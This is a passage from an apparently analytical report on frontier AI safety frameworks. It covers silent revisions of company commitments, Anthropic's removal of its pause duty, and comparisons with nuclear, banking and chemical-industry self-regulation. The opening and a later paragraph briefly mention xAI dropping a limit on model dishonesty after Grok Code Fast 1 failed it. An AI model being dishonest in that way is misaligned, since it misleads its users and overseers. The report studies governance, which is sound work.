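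Awkwardly, deception law can protect a company that admits its failures. Because xAI published both its dishonesty limit and Grok Code Fast 1's failing score, the FTC would struggle to show that anyone who read both was deceived about the model. Under SB 53, by contrast, admitting a breach would not excuse it, and if the limit had been in a legally binding framework, the published score would have been the state's best evidence.

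## Whether a company can rewrite its promise

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can avoid the fine by changing the framework first. The last part of the six-part test is whether a company can quietly rewrite its text in this way. Codings not credited to a published source are original to this report.

### Rules about changing rules

Ostrom divided rules into three levels. Operational rules govern everyday conduct, collective-choice rules set out who can change the operational rules and how, and constitutional rules do the same for the collective-choice rules. In the shared kitchen, the duty to clean the microwave is operational. A rule that staff can change the notice by a majority vote at a monthly meeting is a collective-choice rule. A company policy on who can vote at such meetings is constitutional.

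Someone who dislikes a duty can break it or use a higher-level rule to repeal it. Repeal carries no penalty, so an operational duty is only as secure as the rules for changing it. At Anthropic, a duty to pause training is operational, and the policy's clause on changes is a collective-choice rule. The corporate charter, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors, is constitutional.

| Text | Provision on changes | What it limits |
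|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect and logs the differences. | Who can make a change, and how quietly |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and Leadership decides. | Who can make a change |
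| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The company reviews the framework at least once a year. | Nothing (it only sets a minimum number of reviews) |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | The company discusses improvements at least every twelve months. | Nothing (as above) |
| Seoul commitments | Signatories explain changes and their reasons publicly. | How quietly a signatory can make a change |

None of these provisions requires an outsider's consent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), even the Trust has no veto, because the board only has to consult it. The amendment clause is part of the policy, so the board can change that clause by the same procedure. Its wording has already loosened. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect", but it can now publish the update on the day they take effect.

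The provisions also don't protect a duty that a model has already triggered or is about to trigger. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around its filters. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change shortly before it activated ASL-3 for the first time, later that month.

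A company can also change what a duty requires without amending the text. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company would resolve unintentional ambiguities by following the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and would try to clarify the wording in the next update. OpenAI's provision on rivals similarly lets it lower its safeguards without changing its framework.

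### Measuring unannounced changes

Zhu measured how much of this rewriting companies disclose. The September 2026 study covers 43 published versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each one, or had moved it to another document or to a list of recommendations.

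A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, what the company will disclose, or the consequence of a result. Renumbering a clause or rewording it without changing its force is not material.

Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, and put it in one of three groups:

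- **Announced.** The account tells readers that the commitment changed and in which direction. In April 2026, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog reported exactly that.
- **Partially announced.** The account points to the right area but leaves out the direction or substance. Microsoft used to discuss improvements every six months, and its changelog for the twelve-month version mentions only "adjusting the update cadence".
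- **Silent.** The account doesn't identify the change at all. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling external research and government access to its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

The strict silent revision rate counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient rate does not. If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, then

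strict rate = (*P* + *S*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*), and lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*).

When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 to 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 58/86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes that were not announced at all, is 27/86, or 31%. The table gives the results for the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes.

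| Revision | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
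| Microsoft, first to February 2026 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of any revision.

A reader who relied only on the companies' accounts would not learn what happened to 64% of the changed commitments. For about half of those, the reader would still learn where to look, so 30% is a better estimate of the share of changes the companies left out altogether.

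Longer accounts did not cover the changes much better. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words, while Google DeepMind used 358 words for version 3.1 and had the lowest strict rate. Accounts with more separate items tended to include more of the changes, though eight revisions are too few to be confident of this.

A redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked, discloses changes much better than a written summary. Zhu separately traced Anthropic's revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, and the redline marked all of them. Under the strict standard, a reader with only the two written summaries would have missed two of the five. According to its version history, Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, which made the most changes.

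Some edits don't get a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text, also labeled version 1.1. The original covered models that would "match or" exceed the most capable ones available. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only matched them.

### Which way commitments move

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, Zhu codes 230 (75%) as weakening, removing or relocating the commitment. These include changes that strengthen a commitment in one way and weaken it in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%. Both figures leave out 173 new commitments. If each of these counted as a strengthening, the 230 would make up 48% of all changes. That comparison is too generous to the companies, since a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost promise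 to halt, but it shows that they were adding commitments as well as loosening them.

Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the area of a change about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make clear what had happened to the commitment when they weakened it. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything, and changelog writers may prefer to describe the parts they have built.

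The evidence has other limits. Three large revisions, two by Anthropic and one by Meta, supply 246 of the 392 changes with an account, so they strongly influence the totals. The study has no comparison group, such as banks' compliance policies, to show whether 64% is unusually high. Zhu was the only human coder, and the AI models that repeated the coding disagreed most about partial announcements. The finding that most accounts are incomplete seems secure, but the exact percentages seem unreliable.

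### How Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic's commitment to pause weakened in stages. In version 1.0, the company promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In version 2.0, it said that if it could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu codes this change as a silent weakening. The changelog described the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

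A narrower pause remained in version 2.2 until Anthropic removed it in February 2026. The table compares that pause with the two duties to delay in the current policy.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4, Anthropic in the lead | Version 3.4, careful rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, which is not yet in place | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no rival soon will | Strong evidence that all rivals with such models, now or soon, can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk |
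| Duty | Pause training | Delay work as needed to make such an argument | Delay work as needed to match those rivals' risk reduction |
| End | The security is in place and sufficient | Anthropic has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic has matched them |

Under the current duties, Anthropic doesn't have to delay if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely case. The duties also cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help people make weapons would trigger neither duty.

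However, a footnote to the clause on policy changes weakened the old pause. In it, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Someone who coded only the duty to pause would have missed this exception.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And some of the safeguards it expected to need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought that would undermine the policy's purpose. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral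 commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Along with the Roadmap and Risk Reports, Anthropic added a rule that both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The Trust can refuse, which gives it more power than consultation would. But the board could remove the rule after only consulting the Trust.

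In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more favourable. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, partly because breaking that promise would have drawn public scrutiny. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports. However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and used its exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They preferred an open retreat to that. They also suggested promises that Anthropic could still make on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

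Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had presented the earlier promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break the old policy, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects that a company should answer for breaking a promise even if keeping it would have been a mistake.

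### Promises that their author can cancel

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes much the same argument about Anthropic, writing that a company hasn't committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

This argument doesn't hold in every case. A parliament can repeal its own laws, but the government must obey a law until parliament repeals it. Likewise, an Anthropic engineer who ignored the pause in version 2.2 would have broken a duty they had no power to change. The argument is much stronger when applied to the company as a whole, because the same leaders largely decide both whether to pause and whether to keep the duty to pause.

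The harder a promise is to revise, the more it constrains a company. Suppose a company has a duty to pause, and pausing costs it $10 million a day. If it had to give 90 days' notice before weakening that duty, it would lose $900 million before the change took effect. If it can publish the new text on the day it takes effect, as Anthropic can, it avoids that loss, and the only constraints left are the need to persuade its board and the risk to its reputation.

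In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led work on the new policy, argues that companies should be able to revise their promises easily. Binding promises about a fast-changing technology are hard to get right, he says, and a wrong one can force a company to do things that don't improve safety. For example, the ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its models' weights, and he worries that the company neglected more ordinary security work that would have protected it against many other threats. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad or fine.

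Karnofsky is right that companies should be able to fix a rule that turns out to protect the wrong thing. But a company can also revise a rule because it has become hard to keep, and promises exist largely for that situation. Both reasons played a part in Version 3.0. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to build the expected protections in time without a pause or something close to it. So Anthropic removed the duty as it was becoming more likely to apply. He also argues that pausing alone would probably have been counterproductive. If so, Anthropic should not have made the promise, but that doesn't show that companies should be able to withdraw such promises overnight.

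A framework could let a company revise its policy as it learns and still protect the duties in it. For example, Anthropic could write, "We may strengthen this policy at any time. We may weaken a duty only with the Trust's approval and 90 days after publishing the change, and no change releases us from a duty that a model has already triggered." This would sometimes keep a bad rule in force for three months or longer. The clause would also have to restrict changes to itself or be part of the corporate charter. Otherwise, the board could repeal the clause and then weaken the duties.

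### Explaining a change or listing it

The law lets companies weaken their frameworks but makes it harder to do so quietly. Under SB 53, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises it, a company that changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The EU's Code of Practice places a similar duty on its signatories. Zhu proposes going further by requiring companies to list each change.

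| | California | EU Code of Practice | Zhu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company provides | The new framework and a justification | The new framework and a changelog of how and why it changed | A list of every material change to a commitment, with its direction |
| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office | Anyone who wants to check it against the text |
| Deadline | Thirty days | Five business days | Not specified |

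California's duty has an "or else" because a company that doesn't publish a required document can be fined. But the company has thirty days to tell people about a change and doesn't have to wait before making it. A court might hold the company to the published version until the new one appears, though SB 53 doesn't expressly provide for this.

A company can also justify a revision thoroughly and still not identify most of the changes. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic explained at length why it could no longer make certain promises alone, but it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Karnofsky reasonably asks people to judge revisions on their merits, but they can't judge changes they don't know about.

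There is no sign so far that the duty to justify changes has made companies' accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

xAI's revision of June 30, 2026 raises a more basic question about compliance. Zhu counted 44 material changes, including the removal of the limit on dishonesty, and found no changelog, post or statement explaining them. xAI had presented the previous version as its framework under California law. If the revision was a "material modification", a term that SB 53 doesn't define, xAI had until July 30 to publish a justification. Either Zhu's search missed it or xAI appears not to have published one.

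Readers also need the old text to check what a company says it changed. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, and the framework's changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the site hosting the framework no longer had the three earlier versions. The changelog shows that Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories six days after version 3.0 of its voluntary policy took effect, but readers can't compare the old tiers with the new ones.

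A company that had to list its changes could still make them, and would still decide which ones were material. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty automatically. But a redline shows which words changed, not whether a commitment became weaker or stronger, and Zhu found that Anthropic published nothing that gave the direction of two of the five changes in version 3.1. A company could fix this by labeling each material edit "weaker", "stronger" or "mixed". A regulator could then challenge a specific label if it was plainly wrong.

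## The same coding applied to nuclear power, banking and industry self-regulation

Safety frameworks do badly on the six-part test, and comparing them with the rules of other dangerous industries helps show whether that is unusual. Nuclear power and banking are good comparisons because US law has a counterpart to the Seoul stop pledge in each. When a measurement crosses a set limit, a reactor operator must shut down or fix the fault, and a bank faces restrictions on what it can do. As before, codings without a published source are original to this report.

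### When a reactor must shut down

A US nuclear plant's licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes technical specifications, which set the limits within which the plant may operate. Under section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the applicant proposes these limits based on its own safety analysis, and the NRC may add more. In an NRC example, if the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that becomes the plant's limit. A reactor operator therefore drafts its own rules, which the NRC must approve. An AI developer also writes its own rules under California's law, but doesn't need anyone's approval.

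The specifications contain two kinds of stopping rule. One is the safety limit, which protects the physical barriers that hold in radioactivity. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the reactor must shut down, and the operator cannot restart it without formal permission from the NRC (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). By contrast, OpenAI's halt on a Critical model can end once OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards.

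A limiting condition for operation applies earlier and sets the lowest level of performance at which equipment can still support safe operation, such as two working backup pumps. If one pump breaks, the operator "shall shut down the reactor" or take a remedial step that the specifications allow, until the plant meets the condition again. The remedial step usually has a time limit, and the NRC explains that the operator must put the plant in a safe condition when that time runs out.

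The word "or" gives the operator a choice, like the phrase "as appropriate" in many AI frameworks. But the Commission has already approved every option on the operator's list.

In some respects the nuclear regulations are drafted no better than AI frameworks. The safety-limit clause is passive ("the reactor must be shut down") and names no actor, so a coder has to fill in the licensee as the actor. The regulations also switch between "shall" and "must" for the same duty. Under a newer part of the regulations, a licensee whose plant does not meet a limiting condition "must shut down the plant" or take a permitted remedial action (eCFR).

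The surrounding clauses matter more than the verb. Surveillance requirements oblige the operator to test, calibrate and inspect its equipment, so it can't avoid the trigger by not checking. Four criteria determine which items need a limiting condition. They cover, for example, instruments that detect damage to the coolant system and equipment that experience has shown to be significant for public safety. A company applying for a licence today therefore can't leave an important pump out of its rules. But plants licensed before August 18, 1995, which include most US reactors, don't have to revise their specifications to match.

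The rule also requires automatic protective devices, set to correct a fault before the plant reaches a safety limit. A reactor's specifications are only a document, but they oblige the operator to install machinery that acts without a manager's decision. This counts against Coggins and colleagues' argument that OpenAI's framework can't demand anything because it is only a PDF.

### When a bank runs short of capital

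A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets at their recorded value and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the federal fund that insures deposits. In 1991, after many savings banks failed, Congress required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital falls. The law, in the U.S. Code, sets stricter measures at each lower level of capital. The table uses the simplest of several capital ratios and takes the levels from *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

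| Category | Capital as a share of assets (2011) | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalised | 4% or more | The bank may not make a payout to its owners that would leave it undercapitalised. |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and limits its growth. |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator takes at least one listed measure, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss directors. |
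| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Within 90 days, the regulator appoints a receiver to take over the bank, or documents a better course. |

A bank that misses any one of the ratios drops a category, even if it passes the others.

The duties alternate between the bank and its regulator. If an undercapitalised bank doesn't submit an acceptable plan, or materially fails to carry it out, the regulator must treat it as significantly undercapitalised. This consequence is a true "or else" because it follows a breach. If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must investigate how well the regulator supervised the bank, and the public can request the report. The law sets no penalty for a bad report, but the report gives outsiders the evidence they would need to criticise the regulator.

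A bank can run short of capital without breaching a rule, for example when its borrowers lose their jobs. Sending in a receiver is therefore closer to a corrective measure than to a punishment, but someone other than the bank carries it out.

### The clauses side by side

The table lists three of these duties alongside the Seoul stop pledge. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs the insurance fund.

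| Part | Seoul stop pledge | Reactor limiting condition | Bank's capital plan | Receiver for a bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each signatory | The licensee | An undercapitalised bank | The bank's federal regulator |
| Deontic | "commit not to" | "shall" | "shall" | "shall" |
| Action | Develop or deploy the model | Shut down, or take a permitted remedial step | Submit an acceptable plan | Appoint a receiver, or take another course that the FDIC accepts |
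| Trigger | The company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | The plant does not meet a condition in its licence | Capital falls below the required minimum | Capital reaches the critical level |
| Sanction in the same sentence | None | None | None | None |
| Sanction elsewhere | None | Fines, orders or loss of the licence | Treatment as significantly undercapitalised | None, but an inspector general reviews large losses |
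| Who may amend it | Each company sets and changes its thresholds | The NRC, on the operator's application or its own initiative | Congress changes the duty, and regulators set the ratio | Congress changes the duty, and regulators set the level within fixed bounds |

The contrast is sharpest in the last row. A developer can raise its own threshold and so postpone its duty to stop, whereas a bank can't change the ratios and even its regulator has little discretion over them. By law, the critical level must be at least 2% of assets and no more than 65% of the required minimum. With a minimum of 4%, the regulator can set the critical level only between 2% and 2.6%.

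Changing the nuclear rules is also a public process. NRC's *Technical Specifications* (1995), a final rule published in the government's official journal, added the four criteria for limiting conditions to the regulations. An operator that wants to change its own specifications must apply for a licence amendment, which the NRC can refuse.

### Why the penalty is usually somewhere else

None of the four clauses has a penalty in the same sentence as the duty, which is normal. In *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis*, Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues (2010) used Crawford and Ostrom's grammar to code a 2005 Georgia bill on abortion and the part of a US federal transport law that governs regional planning bodies.

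| Type | Georgia abortion bill | Federal transport law |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 3 | 0 |
| Norms | 110 | 128 |
| Rules | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 117 | 128 |

Only 4 of the 245 statements (fewer than 2%) were rules, even though the coders relaxed the definition by not requiring a second statement to back up each penalty. Two of the four concern a $500 fine for doctors who file reports late, and the other two let courts punish doctors who still don't file.

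Basurto and colleagues knew that this count understated the laws' force. For example, a planning body that ignored the transport law could lose federal money, but the text they coded doesn't state that penalty. But they also saw that if a coder counts the whole legal system behind a statute, nearly every statement in the statute becomes a rule, and the distinction between rules and norms is no longer useful.

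An operator that ignores a limiting condition violates its licence, and the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC fine it for every day the violation continues, or revoke the licence. Their method would still code the reactor clause as a norm, the same type as the Seoul pledge, so that classification can't be right as a guide to enforceability.

A fair comparison has to follow the links between clauses, but only up to a limit. One workable test is to count a sanction only if some provision makes breaching that particular duty, or the document containing it, a ground for a penalty and gives someone the power to impose it. The reactor clause passes because breaching a licence condition is itself punishable. The Seoul pledge fails even on this generous reading, since no provision anywhere penalises a breach of it. A stop clause would pass in a framework that a large developer publishes under California's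 SB 53, but not in a purely voluntary policy.

### A precise trigger that came too late

On paper, prompt corrective action has almost everything the AI frameworks lack: numbers, deadlines, outside enforcers and a regulator that must act. Congress had good reason to require action. In its 1991 study *Bank Supervision*, GAO judged that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases, and it called for tripwires that would force them to act.

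The financial crisis of 2007 onwards was the first serious test. The GAO counted 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period:

- 270 had failed, and every one of them had cost the insurance fund money
- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks
- 46 had merged or closed with little or no loss to the fund
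- 30 were open and out of trouble

Another 25 banks failed without ever triggering the process. Their failures typically cost the fund 29.1% of their assets, compared with 27.7% for banks that had gone through the process, which suggests that it did little to limit losses. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, the GAO estimated that the process had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

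The problem was that measured capital falls only when a bank records a loss, which can be long after its borrowers have stopped paying. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $6 million in capital, a ratio of 6%, which puts it in the top category. If $5 million of its loans are worthless but still on the books, its real capital is $1 million. On the day it writes them off, its ratio drops to about 1%, and the bank falls from the top category to the bottom, skipping the categories in between, where a recovery plan might have helped. Nearly half of the banks that failed after falling below the capital threshold had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

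Other measures gave more warning. The GAO found that a one-standard-deviation rise in unpaid loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8% to 7.8%. At the start of 2008, a model combining several such measures put the risk at about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the tripwire, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

More than 80% of the banks that failed had already been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. Regulators had the power to step in early but used it inconsistently, and in many cases took no enforcement action or waited until the last days. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, but that its reliance on capital and the sudden downturn had limited its effect. So the mandatory rule worked as written but took effect too late, and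 regulators could choose whether to use the powers that could have let them act in time.

There is some evidence that the rule helped. Regulators told the GAO that many banks keep extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and banks that avoided trouble this way would not appear among the 569. The regulators also said the 90-day deadline helped officials close banks despite pressure to give them more time, and that the advance notice brought higher bids from buyers.

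An AI threshold that depends on harm or acceleration that has already happened, like Google DeepMind's for AI research, resembles a trigger based on bank capital. A developer could instead start an investigation at an earlier, less certain sign of danger, and apply the stricter duty only if the investigation confirms the danger. That would produce some false alarms. The GAO acknowledges the same trade-off for banks, since a trigger sensitive enough to catch every failing bank would also catch some healthy ones.

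### Who can waive the rule

Both regimes let officials excuse a company from its duty, much as the discretion clauses in AI frameworks do, but banking law restricts that power. When a bank's capital has been critically low for 90 days, the U.S. Code lets its regulator decide against appointing a receiver only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records its reasons in writing. The decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank's capital is still critically low on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it first reached that level, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless two conditions are met. The regulator must find that the bank is solvent, profitable or becoming so, keeping to its plan and reducing its bad loans, and the heads of both agencies must certify that they don't expect it to fail.

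The NRC has similar discretion. It can grant exemptions from its regulations, amend a licence, or temporarily decline to enforce a specification when forcing a shutdown would do more harm than good. In an emergency, operators may depart from the specifications if they need to act immediately to protect the public.

Even a regulator can use discretion badly. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by December 31 so workers could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's specifications already prohibited such leaks, but nobody had established that one existed. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay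 largely to spare the owner the cost. In 2005, the NRC fined the company more than $5 million.

So an outside enforcer can be as reluctant to act as the company. But an inspector general could examine the NRC's decision and publish what had gone wrong. When OpenAI decides that a safeguard doesn't apply to one of its models, no outside body has the job of reviewing that decision.

### Peer pressure with and without consequences

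The closest comparison for the joint AI pledges is industry self-regulation. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers'. The operators' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

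This arrangement comes much closer than the AI pledges to meeting Crawford and Ostrom's requirements for a rule. INPO has the job of checking, the members have agreed to the consequences in advance, and the insurer can charge a badly run plant more. The arrangement also passes the six-part test's requirement on consequences, because the insurer is separate from any one member, even though its members own it together. But an ordinary outsider could not establish a breach, because the grades are confidential.

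*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that a serious accident at one plant could end the whole industry. One of his cases is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. After the shutdown, it sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and in 1988 the two most senior executives left. That is a heavier consequence than any AI pledge provides for. But the government had already closed the plant, so the case is better evidence of how effective peer pressure can be when backed by a regulator than of what it achieves alone.

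The chemical industry tried the same idea without the penalties. Its US trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but for more than a decade the association didn't require them to have outside auditors check whether they followed the codes.

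*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members of the programme with other chemical companies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, using the reports on toxic releases that US factories must file with the government. Members tended to pollute more for their size and type of business than non-members, and they improved more slowly after the programme began.

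One likely explanation is that members shared the programme's good name whether or not they did what it required. Dirty companies had the most to gain from that name, and with no audits or penalties they risked little by joining. The study can't prove this, because companies chose whether to join the association and those that joined might have differed in other ways. It also measured pollution but not accidents. Still, it is direct evidence against the idea that a public pledge improves conduct by itself. The association later made outside certification a requirement.

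| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the member itself | Inspectors, including staff from rival plants | An internal team and an outside auditor |
| Who learns the result | The member and the association | The plant's chief executive, its peers, the insurer and the NRC | The company's own board committee |
| Consequence for doing badly | None in practice | Higher premiums and pressure from peers | None |

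The Joint Commitment has better monitoring than early Responsible Care, but it does not include reporting the findings to someone outside the company who can act on them, which is how INPO gets its influence. AI companies could add this step without waiting for a law, for instance by agreeing to send each auditor's findings to the other signatories and to any insurer that covers them.

AI developers would find it harder to inspect one another than the utilities did. In the 1980s, most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a plant manager from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would help take its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer from one company would see valuable secrets at another. Independent inspectors would be more realistic.

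### Whether older industries are the wrong yardstick

The main objection to all of these comparisons is that they favor the older industries, whose hazards are much easier to measure than a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals, describes the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young. On this view, it is unfair to mark down an AI company for lacking a reactor-style trigger, because the measurement methods needed to set one don't exist yet.

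The objection is right about thresholds, so a missing number should count less against an AI framework than against a nuclear licence. It is much weaker for rules about who can let work resume after a halt, or who must approve a company's decision to weaken its own rule, because neither depends on better measurement. Banking also shows that a hazard can look more measurable than it is. Regulators had capital ratios to a decimal place, but the ratios did not reveal the problem until it was too late for many banks.

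The history of the reactor rule also counts against the objection. The eCFR traces section 50.36 to a rule published in December 1968, eleven years after the first full-scale US nuclear power plant started up. Regulators added the four criteria for choosing limiting conditions in 1995. They therefore had the legal structure decades before they had settled which equipment most needed a limit, and they improved the limits within that structure.

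A better argument for caution is that AI models change faster than reactors. A reactor can run for forty years on much the same design, whereas a developer may release several models in one year. If each change to a safety rule needed a regulator's approval, the rules could lag behind the models they covered. One answer is to require approval only for changes that weaken a duty. Another is to supervise companies continuously, as the LessWrong essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* recommends. It argues that periodic inspections and standard reports can't keep up with such a fast-moving industry, and that regulators should have broad rights to information and come to know each company well. Nuclear regulators base inspectors at the plants, but the essay treats basing supervisors on site as only one optional feature of such a system.

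*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal of November 2026, borrows from both nuclear and bank regulation. It would have federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI within six months, with safeguards for each level, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants, and would have full access to the companies' models.

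Coded with the grammar, the proposal is stronger than company frameworks on who sets the thresholds and who verifies them, since the government would do the first and someone independent would do the second. Its weak point is the "or else", because the section on consequences mostly concerns AI for military and intelligence missions, where a company that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability and penalties. For a model sold to the public, the proposal requires safeguards to match the hazard level, but it doesn't specify what happens to a company whose safeguards fall short, or whether an examiner could stop a release.

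Three bills in Congress would fill that gap. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, with a licensing system that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A reactor operator who has exceeded a safety limit must similarly get the NRC's approval before restarting, but an AI developer would need approval for every advanced model it releases.

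## How far coders agree, and whether the coding predicts conduct

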